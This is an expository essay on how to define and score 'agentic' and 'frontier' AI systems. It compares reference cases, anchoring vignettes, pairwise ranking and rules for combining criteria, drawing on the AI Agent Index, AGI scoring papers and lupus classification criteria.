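Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated why some items fit a category's name better than others. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, drawn from six categories of 20 members, including vehicles, weapons and fruit. Each attribute was weighted by the number of members that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its attributes' weights. If 14 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, for example, wheels added 14 to the score of each of those 14 vehicles. They then compared the ranking by score with earlier ratings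 of how well each item fitted the category's name. The correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

These categories have the structure Wittgenstein described for games. In four of the six, all 20 members shared only one attribute, and in the other two they shared none. But the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has defining features because they think of its best examples, which have a lot in common. Someone who pictures three coding tools on hearing "agent" could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that all agents share defining features.

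A system can be less typical of a category without having less of the property that defines it. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is just as much a bird. A prototype also depends on the examples used to build it. In the 2024 catalogue *The AI Agent Index*, 50 of the 67 systems specialise in software engineering or in operating a computer. A prototype built from that list would resemble a programmer's assistant, so a household robot would be classed as a marginal agent.

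### Measuring the distance

Once raters have given a new system and a reference case a level on each criterion, they can calculate how far apart the two are. If *x* is the new system's level on a criterion, *r* is the reference case's level and *w* is the criterion's weight, the distance is

*D* = Σ *w* |*x* − *r*|,

added up over all the criteria. The table applies this to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales, with invented weights and ratings. Its last column adds up *w*(*x* − *r*) instead, which keeps the plus and minus signs.

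| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Distance | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Coding agent (reference case) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mail assistant | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Unattended coding agent | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Warehouse robot | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The mail assistant and the unattended coding agent are equally far from the reference case, although the first is less agentic than it and the second is more agentic. Distance can therefore show whether a system is similar to the reference case, but not whether it is more agentic. The signed difference does show this, but it lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. The warehouse robot scores 0 because its greater autonomy offsets its simpler goals, and doubling the weight on goal complexity would put it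 below the reference case.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. The unattended coding agent scores at least as high as the reference case on every criterion and higher on two, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. When a comparison does depend on the weights, somebody has to choose them or fit them to cases that experts have already classified, as some medical researchers do.

The formula also treats every step on a scale as the same size. Rosch and Mervis had a similar worry about their attribute scores, because the difference between one and two items having an attribute may matter more than the difference between 18 and 19. They recalculated the scores with logarithms, which shrink the differences at the top, and the correlations hardly changed. A rater can do a similar check by widening some of the gaps between levels and seeing whether any comparison reverses.

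### ChatGPT-4o as the comparison product

A prototype is a typical member of a category, so it is a poor guide to where the category ends. A catalogue that has to include or exclude each system needs a reference case near the boundary. *The AI Agent Index* used a product just outside the boundary, excluding systems without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o", as judged on the four properties from Chan and colleagues. Its *Further Details* page does not define an agent, but explains that the criteria aim to capture systems that could have significant impacts.

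The catalogue lists Taskade, Vonage AI Virtual Assistant, Talkdesk, IBM WatsonX and ActionAgents as examples of products excluded by the comparison. Other rules excluded AutoGPT and OpenAI Swarm, which were development frameworks without a qualifying flagship system, and MentatBot, which proposes software fixes and could not take on a diverse range of open-ended tasks. The compilers also mention that many customer-service products described as "agentic" did not qualify.

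"Meaningfully higher" leaves a good deal to judgement. A customer-service bot that issues refunds without approval but follows a fixed script affects the world more directly than a chatbot that only writes text, yet it needs much more precise instructions. Whether it has more agency overall depends on how a rater weighs these properties against each other. *The AI Agent Index* does not assign weights to its four properties or rate ChatGPT-4o on any of them, and it acknowledges that it was sometimes hard to decide whether a system met the criteria.

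The last step of their decision chart also explicitly allowed them to include systems that did not strictly fit. They say they used this discretion only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released to outside users, such as OpenAI's o3 and Project Mariner. This use was fairly narrow and they disclosed it, but a smaller company with a similar unreleased system could not count on the same treatment.

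The reference case itself can change. According to a footnote, users of ChatGPT-4o could at that time customise its standing instructions, hold open-ended conversations with it and have it search the web and summarise what it found. OpenAI has since added the agent mode, which automates a browser. If the comparison is with today's ChatGPT, a browser assistant that was clearly above the bar in 2024 might now only match it and so lose its place in the catalogue, even though the assistant itself has not changed.

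The compilers avoided this within their own catalogue by fixing everything at 31 December 2024. Anyone who wants to extend it has to use a one-sentence footnote to compare new systems with a product that may no longer exist in that form. Companies also don't announce every change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies altering a product after release by training the model further, making it cheaper to run or changing how several copies of it work together. It cites a tool called stampr-AI, which checks a model's "fingerprints" for such changes. A reference case needs a version, a date, a list of tools and settings and, ideally, a stored record of what the system did on a set of tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* states a minimum level of autonomy instead of depending on a named product.

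### "Frontier" as a moving comparison

Some terms are meant to shift over time. "Frontier" models are roughly the most capable ones at a given time, so any definition has to refer to other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, uses such a definition for membership. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or of tests for high-risk capabilities. The Forum made this wider than "state of the art" so that more companies could contribute to its work.

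Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the companies that build frontier AI. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They consider this definition similar to the Forum's and say the main difference is that theirs also covers whole systems.

Suppose the best model a year ago scored 60 on a suite of tests and the best today scores 90. A new model that scores 65 is at the frontier under both definitions. In a year, the threshold will be 90, and the same model will be well short of the frontier.

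The two definitions can disagree when a company delays a release. Suppose a developer finishes a model that scores 80 and releases it widely six months later, when the best widely deployed model scores 70. Fifteen months after the model was finished, it has been widely deployed for only nine months, so the Forum's bar is still 70. Brundage and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether the state of the art includes unreleased models. If it does, their bar is already 80, and a rival model that scores 75 would then be a frontier model under the Forum's definition but not under theirs.

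A threshold that moves with the leading systems is useful when the concern is novelty. Brundage and colleagues want audits to concentrate on the most capable systems partly because people understand new systems least. A moving threshold also keeps the number of models manageable and fairly steady, which might suit a regulator with a fixed staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected how many new models would be trained with computing power close to that of the largest model. Its median projection for each year from 2025 to 2028 was 14 to 16 models using at least a tenth as much as the largest, and 6 to 8 using at least about a third as much.

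The same property makes "frontier" a bad stand-in for "dangerous". A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after a better model appears. If the danger comes from what a model can do, the threshold should stay fixed, and older models should remain above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* similarly says that whether a relative threshold for computing power is preferable depends partly on whether risk follows the absolute amount used or the amount relative to the leaders. The think tank Third Way argues that whether a policy captures the most worrying capabilities matters more than which definition of a frontier model is technically correct.

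Brundage and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their time limit. If the best score had risen only from 60 to 62 in the past year, only models scoring between 60 and 62 would qualify, so a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. A burst of progress would bring more into scope. The definition could also miss a specialised system that has a dangerous ability but does badly on general benchmarks, and they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. The Forum's definition handles this problem better because it includes high-risk capability tests as well as general ones, though it still covers only general-purpose models.

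### Putting strict and lenient raters on one scale

Reference cases can also show how each rater uses a scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) starts from a problem that the economist Amartya Sen described. People in the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar apply different standards to the word "ill". Those in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while those in Bihar, where health care is poor, report the least.

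The remedy is a set of anchoring vignettes, short fixed descriptions that every respondent scores on the same scale as the thing of interest. Since the descriptions are the same for everyone, differences in how people score them reflect differences in how they use the scale, apart from random error. In its simplest form, with two vignettes, the correction is

adjusted rating = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁),

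where *y* is the rater's score for the thing of interest and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the same rater's scores for the lower and higher vignettes. A result of 0 means level with the lower vignette, and 1 means level with the higher one.

Suppose three engineers score a new assistant's autonomy from 0 to 10, and score two vignettes on the same scale. In the low-autonomy vignette, an assistant drafts an email and waits for its user to send it. In the high-autonomy vignette, an assistant books and pays for a trip, then rebooks it after a cancellation, all without asking.

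| | Lower vignette | Higher vignette | New assistant | Adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 1 | 5 | 4 | (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 |
| Engineer B | 3 | 7 | 6 | (6 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.75 |
| Engineer C | 4 | 9 | 6 | (6 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.40 |

A and B agree about the assistant, and their scores differ only because A is a stricter marker. B and C both gave it a 6, but C, unlike B, thinks it is closer to the email drafter than to the travel booker. The engineers now know that this is the disagreement to discuss.

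Correcting people's self-ratings by how they rate the same reference cases can reverse a finding. In 2002 King and colleagues asked people in two Chinese provinces and three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, yet the Mexicans reported less say than the Chinese. Respondents also rated the say of five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. The one with the least say, Moses, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence". Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After correction, the Mexicans' ratings were higher than the Chinese ones.

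This evidence comes from people rating their own lives, so it doesn't show how well the method works for engineers rating software. The method might fail if either of King and colleagues' two assumptions doesn't hold. The first, response consistency, is that each rater applies the same standard to the vignettes as to the thing being rated. An independent rater has little reason not to, but a developer might well score its own product more generously than an imaginary competitor. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all raters understand a description in the same way, apart from random error. If one engineer rates the travel booker on its independence and another mainly on the money it can spend, they are scoring different properties. Agenticness probably covers too many different properties for a single set of vignettes. King and colleagues recommend a separate set for each dimension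 of a concept, which here would mean one for autonomy, another for goal complexity and so on.

The formula also assumes that raters stretch or shift the scale evenly. King and colleagues offer it as a simplified illustration. Their basic method is cruder but safer, and records only whether the thing being rated falls below, level with, between or above the vignettes. Two vignettes give five possible positions, and all three engineers' ratings would fall in the middle one, so the disagreement with C would disappear. More vignettes give finer distinctions, and King and colleagues usually use five to seven. The method recovers less information when raters score two vignettes the same or put them in the wrong order.

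Extra descriptions take raters time, but not everyone has to score them. In *Comparability of self rated health*, a six-country survey by Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), 3,012 people rated their own health, but only 406 of them also rated vignettes. King and colleagues also tried a shortcut, asking people to choose the vignette closest to their own situation, but it worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind at once. A rater who has to choose which of six reference systems a new one most resembles could have the same problem.

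A written vignette has an advantage over ChatGPT-4o as a reference case because no company can update it. But it can still go out of date. If most new systems are more autonomous than the travel booker, they will all be placed in the top position, and the scheme's designers will have to add a more autonomous case.

### Ranking in pairs

Raters can avoid scales by comparing two systems at a time and saying which is more agentic. Their strictness then makes no difference, because a harsh rater and a generous one can still put two systems in the same order. Judgements about pairs can also provide a lot of information. Rosch and Mervis reported a study in which 15 people per category rated the similarity of all 210 possible pairs of 21 words. When the researchers turned the ratings into a map, the items with the highest attribute scores lay nearest the centre.

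A common way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *a* and sets the probability that a rater picks system *i* over system *j* at

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*)).

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a system whose strength is higher by 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time. The probabilities depend only on differences in strength, so adding 10 to every strength changes none of them. The model therefore has no natural zero and no point at which a system starts to be an agent. Raters could rank ten thermostats from most to least agentic without implying that any of them is an agent.

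The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added. Comparing every pair among the 67 systems in *The AI Agent Index* would take 2,211 judgements, though raters can skip many of them once the rough order is clear. A harder problem appears when raters care about different criteria. Suppose one rater orders three systems, from highest to lowest, as coding agent, trading program, robot; another as trading program, robot, coding agent; and a third as robot, coding agent, trading program. By two votes to one, the coding agent ranks above the trading program, the trading program above the robot, and the robot above the coding agent, so the votes produce no overall ranking even though each rater is consistent.

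When the raters agree on an order, they can set a cut-off by adding a reference case to the list. If they add ChatGPT-4o as the 2024 footnote describes it, every system ranked above it has more agency than it does. The raters must still decide how much more agency counts as "meaningful".

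## Combining criteria into a score or verdict

A rater who compares whole systems in pairs weighs the criteria mentally, but a scheme that rates each criterion separately needs an explicit rule for combining the ratings. The choice of rule can matter as much as the ratings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published profiles of four systems, and one, two, three or all four of them count as agentic, depending on the rule.

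### Six rules

In the table, *n* is the number of criteria and *xᵢ* is a system's rating on criterion *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A system meets a criterion if its rating is at least *c*. The weights *wᵢ* add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| All required | *xᵢ* ≥ *c* for every *i* | Every criterion is necessary |
| Any one sufficient | *xᵢ* ≥ *c* for at least one *i* | Each criterion is enough by itself |
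| At least *k* of *n* | *xᵢ* ≥ *c* for at least *k* of the criteria | The criteria are interchangeable |
| Weighted sum | *S* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* | Criteria trade off at a fixed rate, and all steps on a scale are equal |
| Geometric mean | *G* = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *xₙ*)^(1/*n*) | Halving any rating does the same damage, and a zero is fatal |
| Minimum | *M* = the lowest *xᵢ* | Only the weakest criterion matters, and levels on different scales are comparable |

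The weighted sum, the geometric mean and the minimum give a score, so a scheme that needs a verdict must add a cut-off. The other rules give a verdict directly. "All required" gives the same verdict as the minimum with a cut-off of *c*, because a system's lowest rating reaches *c* only if all its ratings do.

The rules differ mainly in how much compensation they allow, or how far strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. A weighted sum allows it at a fixed rate. If autonomy has a weight of 0.4 and generality 0.2, a gain of 0.2 on generality cancels a loss of 0.1 on autonomy. The geometric mean multiplies the ratings, so as a weak rating approaches zero, offsetting it takes larger and larger gains elsewhere, and a rating of zero can't be offset at all. The minimum allows no compensation because the score is simply the lowest rating.

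Whether a high score on one criterion should offset a low score on another depends on the criteria. Scores on two tests of planning can reasonably offset each other, since a system may do badly on one by chance. But if a security team rates assistants on their access to company accounts and on their freedom from supervision, adding the two ratings would overstate the danger from an assistant with no access, which can't damage the accounts however little anyone supervises it.

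### Four systems under the six rules

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They don't combine the ratings. The figures in brackets are the ratings divided by 5.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 (0.6) | 1 (0.2) | 2 (0.4) | 1 (0.2) |
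| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 (0.4) | 2 (0.4) | 3 (0.6) | 3 (0.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 (0.6) | 3 (0.6) | 4 (0.8) | 3 (0.6) |
| Waymo | 4 (0.8) | 4 (0.8) | 4 (0.8) | 2 (0.4) |

AlphaGo plays Go without human help, but people start and end its games, and it can't affect anything outside them. ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Waymo's cars move through real traffic and rarely need a person, but they only drive. These ratings are two researchers' illustrations, not measurements. The systems are old, and developers have long since replaced both language models, but the ratings still show what the rules do.

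The next table applies the rules with equal weights. A system meets a criterion at level 3 (0.6), the level of autonomy that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* requires.

| Rule | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All required | No | No | Yes | No |
| At least 3 of 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| At least 2 of 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any one sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
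| Weighted sum | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Waymo has the highest weighted sum because its autonomy and efficacy make up for its narrowness. When each system is ranked by its lowest score instead, Waymo falls to joint second with ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot that can't do anything by itself except write. That tie is hard to accept as a ranking of agents, and it occurs because taking the minimum doesn't let high scores on other criteria offset low generality.

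In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, something that pursues no goal is not an agent, but a weighted sum can still give it a positive score. A Waymo car with its goal complexity set to 0 and its other ratings unchanged would score 0.50, the same as ChatGPT-3.5. The geometric mean and the minimum would both give it 0, as the definition requires.

A cut-off chosen for one rule also doesn't carry over to another. The geometric mean of a set of ratings is never higher than their ordinary average, so a cut-off of 0.68 would include Waymo under the equally weighted sum but no system under the geometric mean.

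These averages belong to a single family. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the general formula

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *xₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *p* sets the amount of compensation. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the minimum. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low ratings more heavily than the geometric mean does. Claude and Waymo have exactly the same harmonic mean, 0.64. Waymo therefore leads at every *p* above −1 and Claude at every *p* below it, so anyone who ranks the two has taken a position on compensation, knowingly or not.

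### Why adding levels assumes equal steps

The levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no defined distances between them. A weighted sum still treats every step between levels as the same size, as does the distance formula for reference cases.

Someone who thinks the biggest step in generality is from related tasks to different domains (level 2 to 3) could replace the six evenly spaced values with 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The order of the levels and the raters' ratings stay the same, but Claude's average rises to 0.675 and Waymo's falls to 0.65, so Claude now leads.

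The geometric mean requires a stronger assumption because it depends on ratios. It treats a rise from level 1 to level 2 as a doubling, just like a rise from level 2 to level 4. The rules that count criteria avoid this problem because they depend only on which side of the cut-off a system is on for each criterion. However, they discard information. With a cut-off of level 3, a system at level 5 on every criterion gets the same verdict as one at level 3 on every criterion.

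A rating error of one level can matter as much as the spacing between levels. If a rater classed live software as a physical environment instead of a mediated one and left the degree of impact unchanged, Claude's efficacy would rise to 4 and its average would equal Waymo's.

### Changing the weights

In a weighted sum, the order of three of the six pairs of these systems doesn't depend on the weights. On every dimension, Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo scores at least as high as AlphaGo. The order of the other three pairs depends on the weights.

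| Weights (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality) | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A Go program outranks ChatGPT-3.5 when autonomy has the most weight, and ChatGPT-3.5 outranks a driverless car when generality does. With a cut-off of 0.6, Claude qualifies in every row and Waymo in all but the one that favours generality.

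The condition for Claude to overtake Waymo is simple. Waymo is one level higher on autonomy and one level higher on efficacy, Claude is one level higher on generality, and they tie on goal complexity. Claude therefore leads exactly when

*w*(generality) > *w*(autonomy) + *w*(efficacy).

This would hold for a quarter of all possible sets of weights if each set counted equally. Readers learn more from a designer who publishes such a condition than from one who publishes only a ranking, because they can check the condition against their own priorities.

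Without generality, the most doubtful of the four marks of agency, Waymo ranks first under the minimum, with 0.8 to Claude's 0.6, and passes the "all required" test. Whether a criterion is included can therefore matter more than its exact weight.

### What a checklist permits

Checklists of the form "at least *k* of *n*" suit family-resemblance terms because they make no single criterion compulsory. They also admit a wide variety of things. A checklist that requires any five of eight criteria has

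56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93

qualifying combinations: 56 ways to meet exactly five criteria, 28 to meet six, 8 to meet seven and 1 to meet all eight. Two systems that each meet five can have as few as 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 in common.

The eight criteria might be acting without approval, using tools, changing things outside the system, planning, remembering past sessions, learning in use, accepting loose instructions and handling many kinds of task. An automated bookkeeper that meets the first five would qualify as "agentic", and so would a tutor that can only talk but meets the last five. The two systems share only planning and memory. A rule requiring every "agentic" system to have an undo function would make sense for the bookkeeper but not for the tutor, which changes nothing outside itself that would need undoing.

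Raising *k* makes qualifying systems more alike. If a system must meet at least seven of eight criteria, nine combinations qualify, and any two qualifying systems share at least six criteria. But raising *k* also brings the checklist closer to a list of necessary conditions, which the family-resemblance argument was meant to avoid. A compromise is to make one or two criteria compulsory and count the rest, so that all qualifying systems share at least the property that a rule is about.

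### The rule of the 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* combines two of the rules in three blocks. A system has to meet

(all 4 agency criteria) and (at least 1 of 3 impact criteria) and (all 3 practicality criteria).

The agency criteria are autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. The compilers turned some into requirements an outsider can check, such as write access to a computer. For goal complexity, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.

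A system meets the impact requirement if it attracts enough public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project), or if its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to one of several industry or transparency groups. To meet the practicality criteria, it must be a public product that works with minimal configuration and performs general-purpose tasks.

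Ten yes-or-no criteria have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and only seven of them qualify, one for each way of meeting at least one of the three impact criteria. Any two systems in the catalogue therefore have at least seven criteria in common, so the group is far more uniform than a five-of-eight checklist could guarantee. The impact criteria, of which a system needs to meet only one, are much looser. Two of them describe the developer, so an obscure product from a large company passes, while a start-up's product has to attract 10,000 searches.

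Under an "all required" rule, one doubtful rating can exclude a system, so each cut-off needs a precise meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives its autonomy cut-off two meanings. It takes the requirement to do most tasks independently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, then equates it with Feng and colleagues' Level 2, where the user and the agent plan and work together. An agent that does a third of the work alongside its user fits the second description but not the first. The rating also depends on the stage of use. According to the AI Agent Index website, enterprise agents operate at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at Levels 3 to 5 once deployed, so some would fail a strict reading of the cut-off if raters looked only at the design stage.

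The compilers found 95 candidates by sending research queries to language models, checked the list against other catalogues and ended with 30 systems. They kept ambiguous candidates on the list until they had studied them in detail. They also merged some companies' ready-made agents and agent-building tools into single entries, so the pass rate was not simply 30 out of 95.

Waymo would fail this test despite its high autonomy, because the practicality block excludes agents built for one domain. This exclusion is sensible for a catalogue of general-purpose products, but it means a system's absence from the catalogue is not evidence that it isn't agentic.

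### Ten abilities in one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The overall score gives a weight of 10 per cent to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on a century of mental testing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

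Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a zero for memory should lower the score more than a zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while one that retains nothing between sessions lacks something essential. He offers alternative weights, which he calls illustrative, based partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people.

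| Ability | GPT-4, points out of 10 | GPT-5, points out of 10 | Reynolds's weight, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8 |
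| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **100** |

Reynolds's weights raise GPT-4's published score to about 30 per cent and GPT-5's to about 64. His main complaint was that equal weights give too high a score to a system without lasting memory, but his own weights give it an even higher one, because they reduce memory storage from 10 per cent to 7. He splits one human ability, long-term storage and retrieval, into two and gives each half a small weight. He also proposes a separate test of whether a system retains what it has learned after a delay, which addresses his complaint much better than the weights do.

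The episode illustrates a general limit of weighted sums. A weight determines how many points a system loses for a failure, but no ordinary weight can make an ability essential. If memory storage had a weight of 30 per cent, a system with no memory could still score 70 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations and warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but 0 for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument for a scoring method closer to taking the minimum than to adding the scores.

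Fourati takes up that argument. He finds that GPT-5's score falls from an earlier total of 58 per cent to 16 per cent under the geometric mean and 0 under the harmonic mean. On his preferred measure, which averages the scores over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

The score of 16 is questionable. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number he picks. Using a hundredth of human ability instead of a millionth would raise the score from 16 to about 39, yet nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell the two apart.

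He also points out that his averaged scores are close to the models' results on other hard tests. For instance, versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to his 24 per cent for GPT-5 than to 58 per cent. This is weak support, since it rests on two models and there is no reason a percentage on one test should equal a percentage on another.

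His more useful finding is that each ability score is itself a sum of smaller ones, so high sub-scores have already compensated for low ones before anyone combines the ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent on reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, the skill of inferring an unstated rule from feedback. A weighted geometric mean of the same sub-scores gives 19 per cent.

None of this affects the verdict in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, because they reserve the label AGI for a score of 100 per cent. A system can reach that score only with full marks on every ability, so their rule for the verdict is "all required". Compensation distorts only the scores below 100, which people use to judge how far away AGI is. A sum has some advantages for that purpose, because it rises whenever any ability improves, while a minimum would have stayed at 0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

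The score also depends on which abilities are included. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills such as movement and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory for its measure of generality but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. It divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning, so a chatbot with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 50 per cent.

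### Where weights come from

Equal weighting is the default because it is easy to explain, hard to manipulate, and doesn't require anyone to defend particular weights. But it makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides the concept. Chan and colleagues list goal-directedness and long-term planning as two of four properties, so equal weights would give goals and planning half of the total score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover both under goal complexity, so in their scheme goals and planning would get a quarter.

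Experts can supply weights instead. Most people can't say whether autonomy deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.35, but they can choose between two concrete cases. For *Scleroderma clinical trials consortium classification criteria for systemic sclerosis heart involvement*, cardiologists and rheumatologists saw pairs of imaginary patients and picked the patient in each pair more likely to have heart disease caused by scleroderma, a disorder of the immune system. Software then calculated weights from their choices, and the researchers rounded them to whole numbers.

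The same reasoning applies to AI systems. If the steps between levels are equal, an expert who calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet more agentic than Waymo implies that generality outweighs autonomy and efficacy combined. An expert who rejects that implication must change the verdict, a rating or the spacing of the levels. Enough such judgments confine the weights to a narrow range, but the weights still reflect only what the experts believe.

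The remaining source of weights is data. Researchers collect cases whose correct classifications they already know, then adjust the weights until the rule reproduces those classifications. Medicine has developed this method much further than AI research has.

### How doctors built a scoring rule for lupus

Like contested AI safety terms, systemic lupus erythematosus (lupus), an autoimmune disease, covers cases that can differ widely. One patient may have damaged kidneys, while another has a rash and painful joints. Researchers need a common definition so that different drug trials study comparable patients. *2019 EULAR/ACR Classification Criteria for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Aringer, Costenbader and Daikh, 2019) describes how two professional bodies produced one.

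Their rule has an entry criterion and a weighted sum:

1. The patient must at some time have tested positive for antinuclear antibodies, which attack the contents of the body's own cells.
2. Doctors then look for signs of the disease in ten domains, seven clinical and three immunological. Each sign is worth between 2 and 10 points, and doctors count it only if lupus is its most likely explanation.
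3. Only the highest-scoring sign in each domain counts.
4. A patient with 10 points or more qualifies.

This system combines several kinds of rule. No number of points can make up for a negative antibody test. After a positive test, a single 10-point sign is enough, and smaller signs can add up to the same total. Only one sign counts per domain, so correlated signs in the same domain aren't counted twice. The same precaution would also make sense for agenticness schemes whose criteria overlap.

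The weights began as expert judgement. A panel of 17 made 74 choices between pairs of criteria, and software converted these choices into provisional points, with a maximum of 305. The panel set the cut-off at a score above 83, where all its members agreed that a patient had lupus.

Aringer and colleagues then tested the draft on 501 lupus patients and 500 people with similar conditions. The experts' cut-off had a specificity (the share of other cases rejected) of 98.8 per cent but a sensitivity (the share of true cases accepted) of only 81.6 per cent, so it missed about 92 of the patients. A cut-off of 70, chosen from the data, missed about 23 but wrongly accepted about 24 people instead of 6. The experts had set their cut-off at the score where they felt certain, which is a natural choice for a panel but excludes many real cases.

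Some patients with unmistakable lupus still scored below the threshold, mostly those with joint problems or low white blood cell counts. The researchers raised the points for those signs, simplified all the weights to whole numbers, and tested the final rule on 1,270 cases they had not used to fit it.

| Rule | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 criteria | 82.8 | 93.4 |
| 2012 criteria | 96.7 | 83.7 |
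| 2019 criteria | 96.1 | 93.4 |

The new rule is as good as the 1997 criteria at ruling out other conditions, and it finds almost as many true cases as the 2012 criteria. The test probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because its 1,270 cases came from the same pool of hospitals as the cases used to fit the rule, and because the researchers had dropped 68 patients on whom the judging experts couldn't agree, who were presumably among the hardest to classify.

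Later checks by others gave mixed results. *Validation and optimization of classification criteria for childhood-onset systemic lupus erythematosus* found 95.3 per cent sensitivity and 97.8 per cent specificity in a group of Chinese children, and the best cut-off was again 10. *Limited sensitivity and specificity of the ACR/EULAR-2019 classification criteria for SLE* reports a specificity of only 77 to 81 per cent among British children. However, that study used the 1997 criteria as its reference standard, so some of the apparent false positives may be patients whom the older criteria missed.

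The entry criterion also has a drawback, because it excludes lupus patients who test negative, however ill they are. Aringer and colleagues justified it with a review of 64 studies, which implied that about 2 per cent of lupus patients test negative. *SLE classification criteria* cites another study that found 6.2 per cent.

Rival rules can also disagree even when each has been carefully fitted. *Assessment of EULAR/ACR-2019, SLICC-2012 and ACR-1997 Classification Criteria in SLE* applied all three sets of criteria to patients with long-standing lupus, and only 51.9 per cent met all three.

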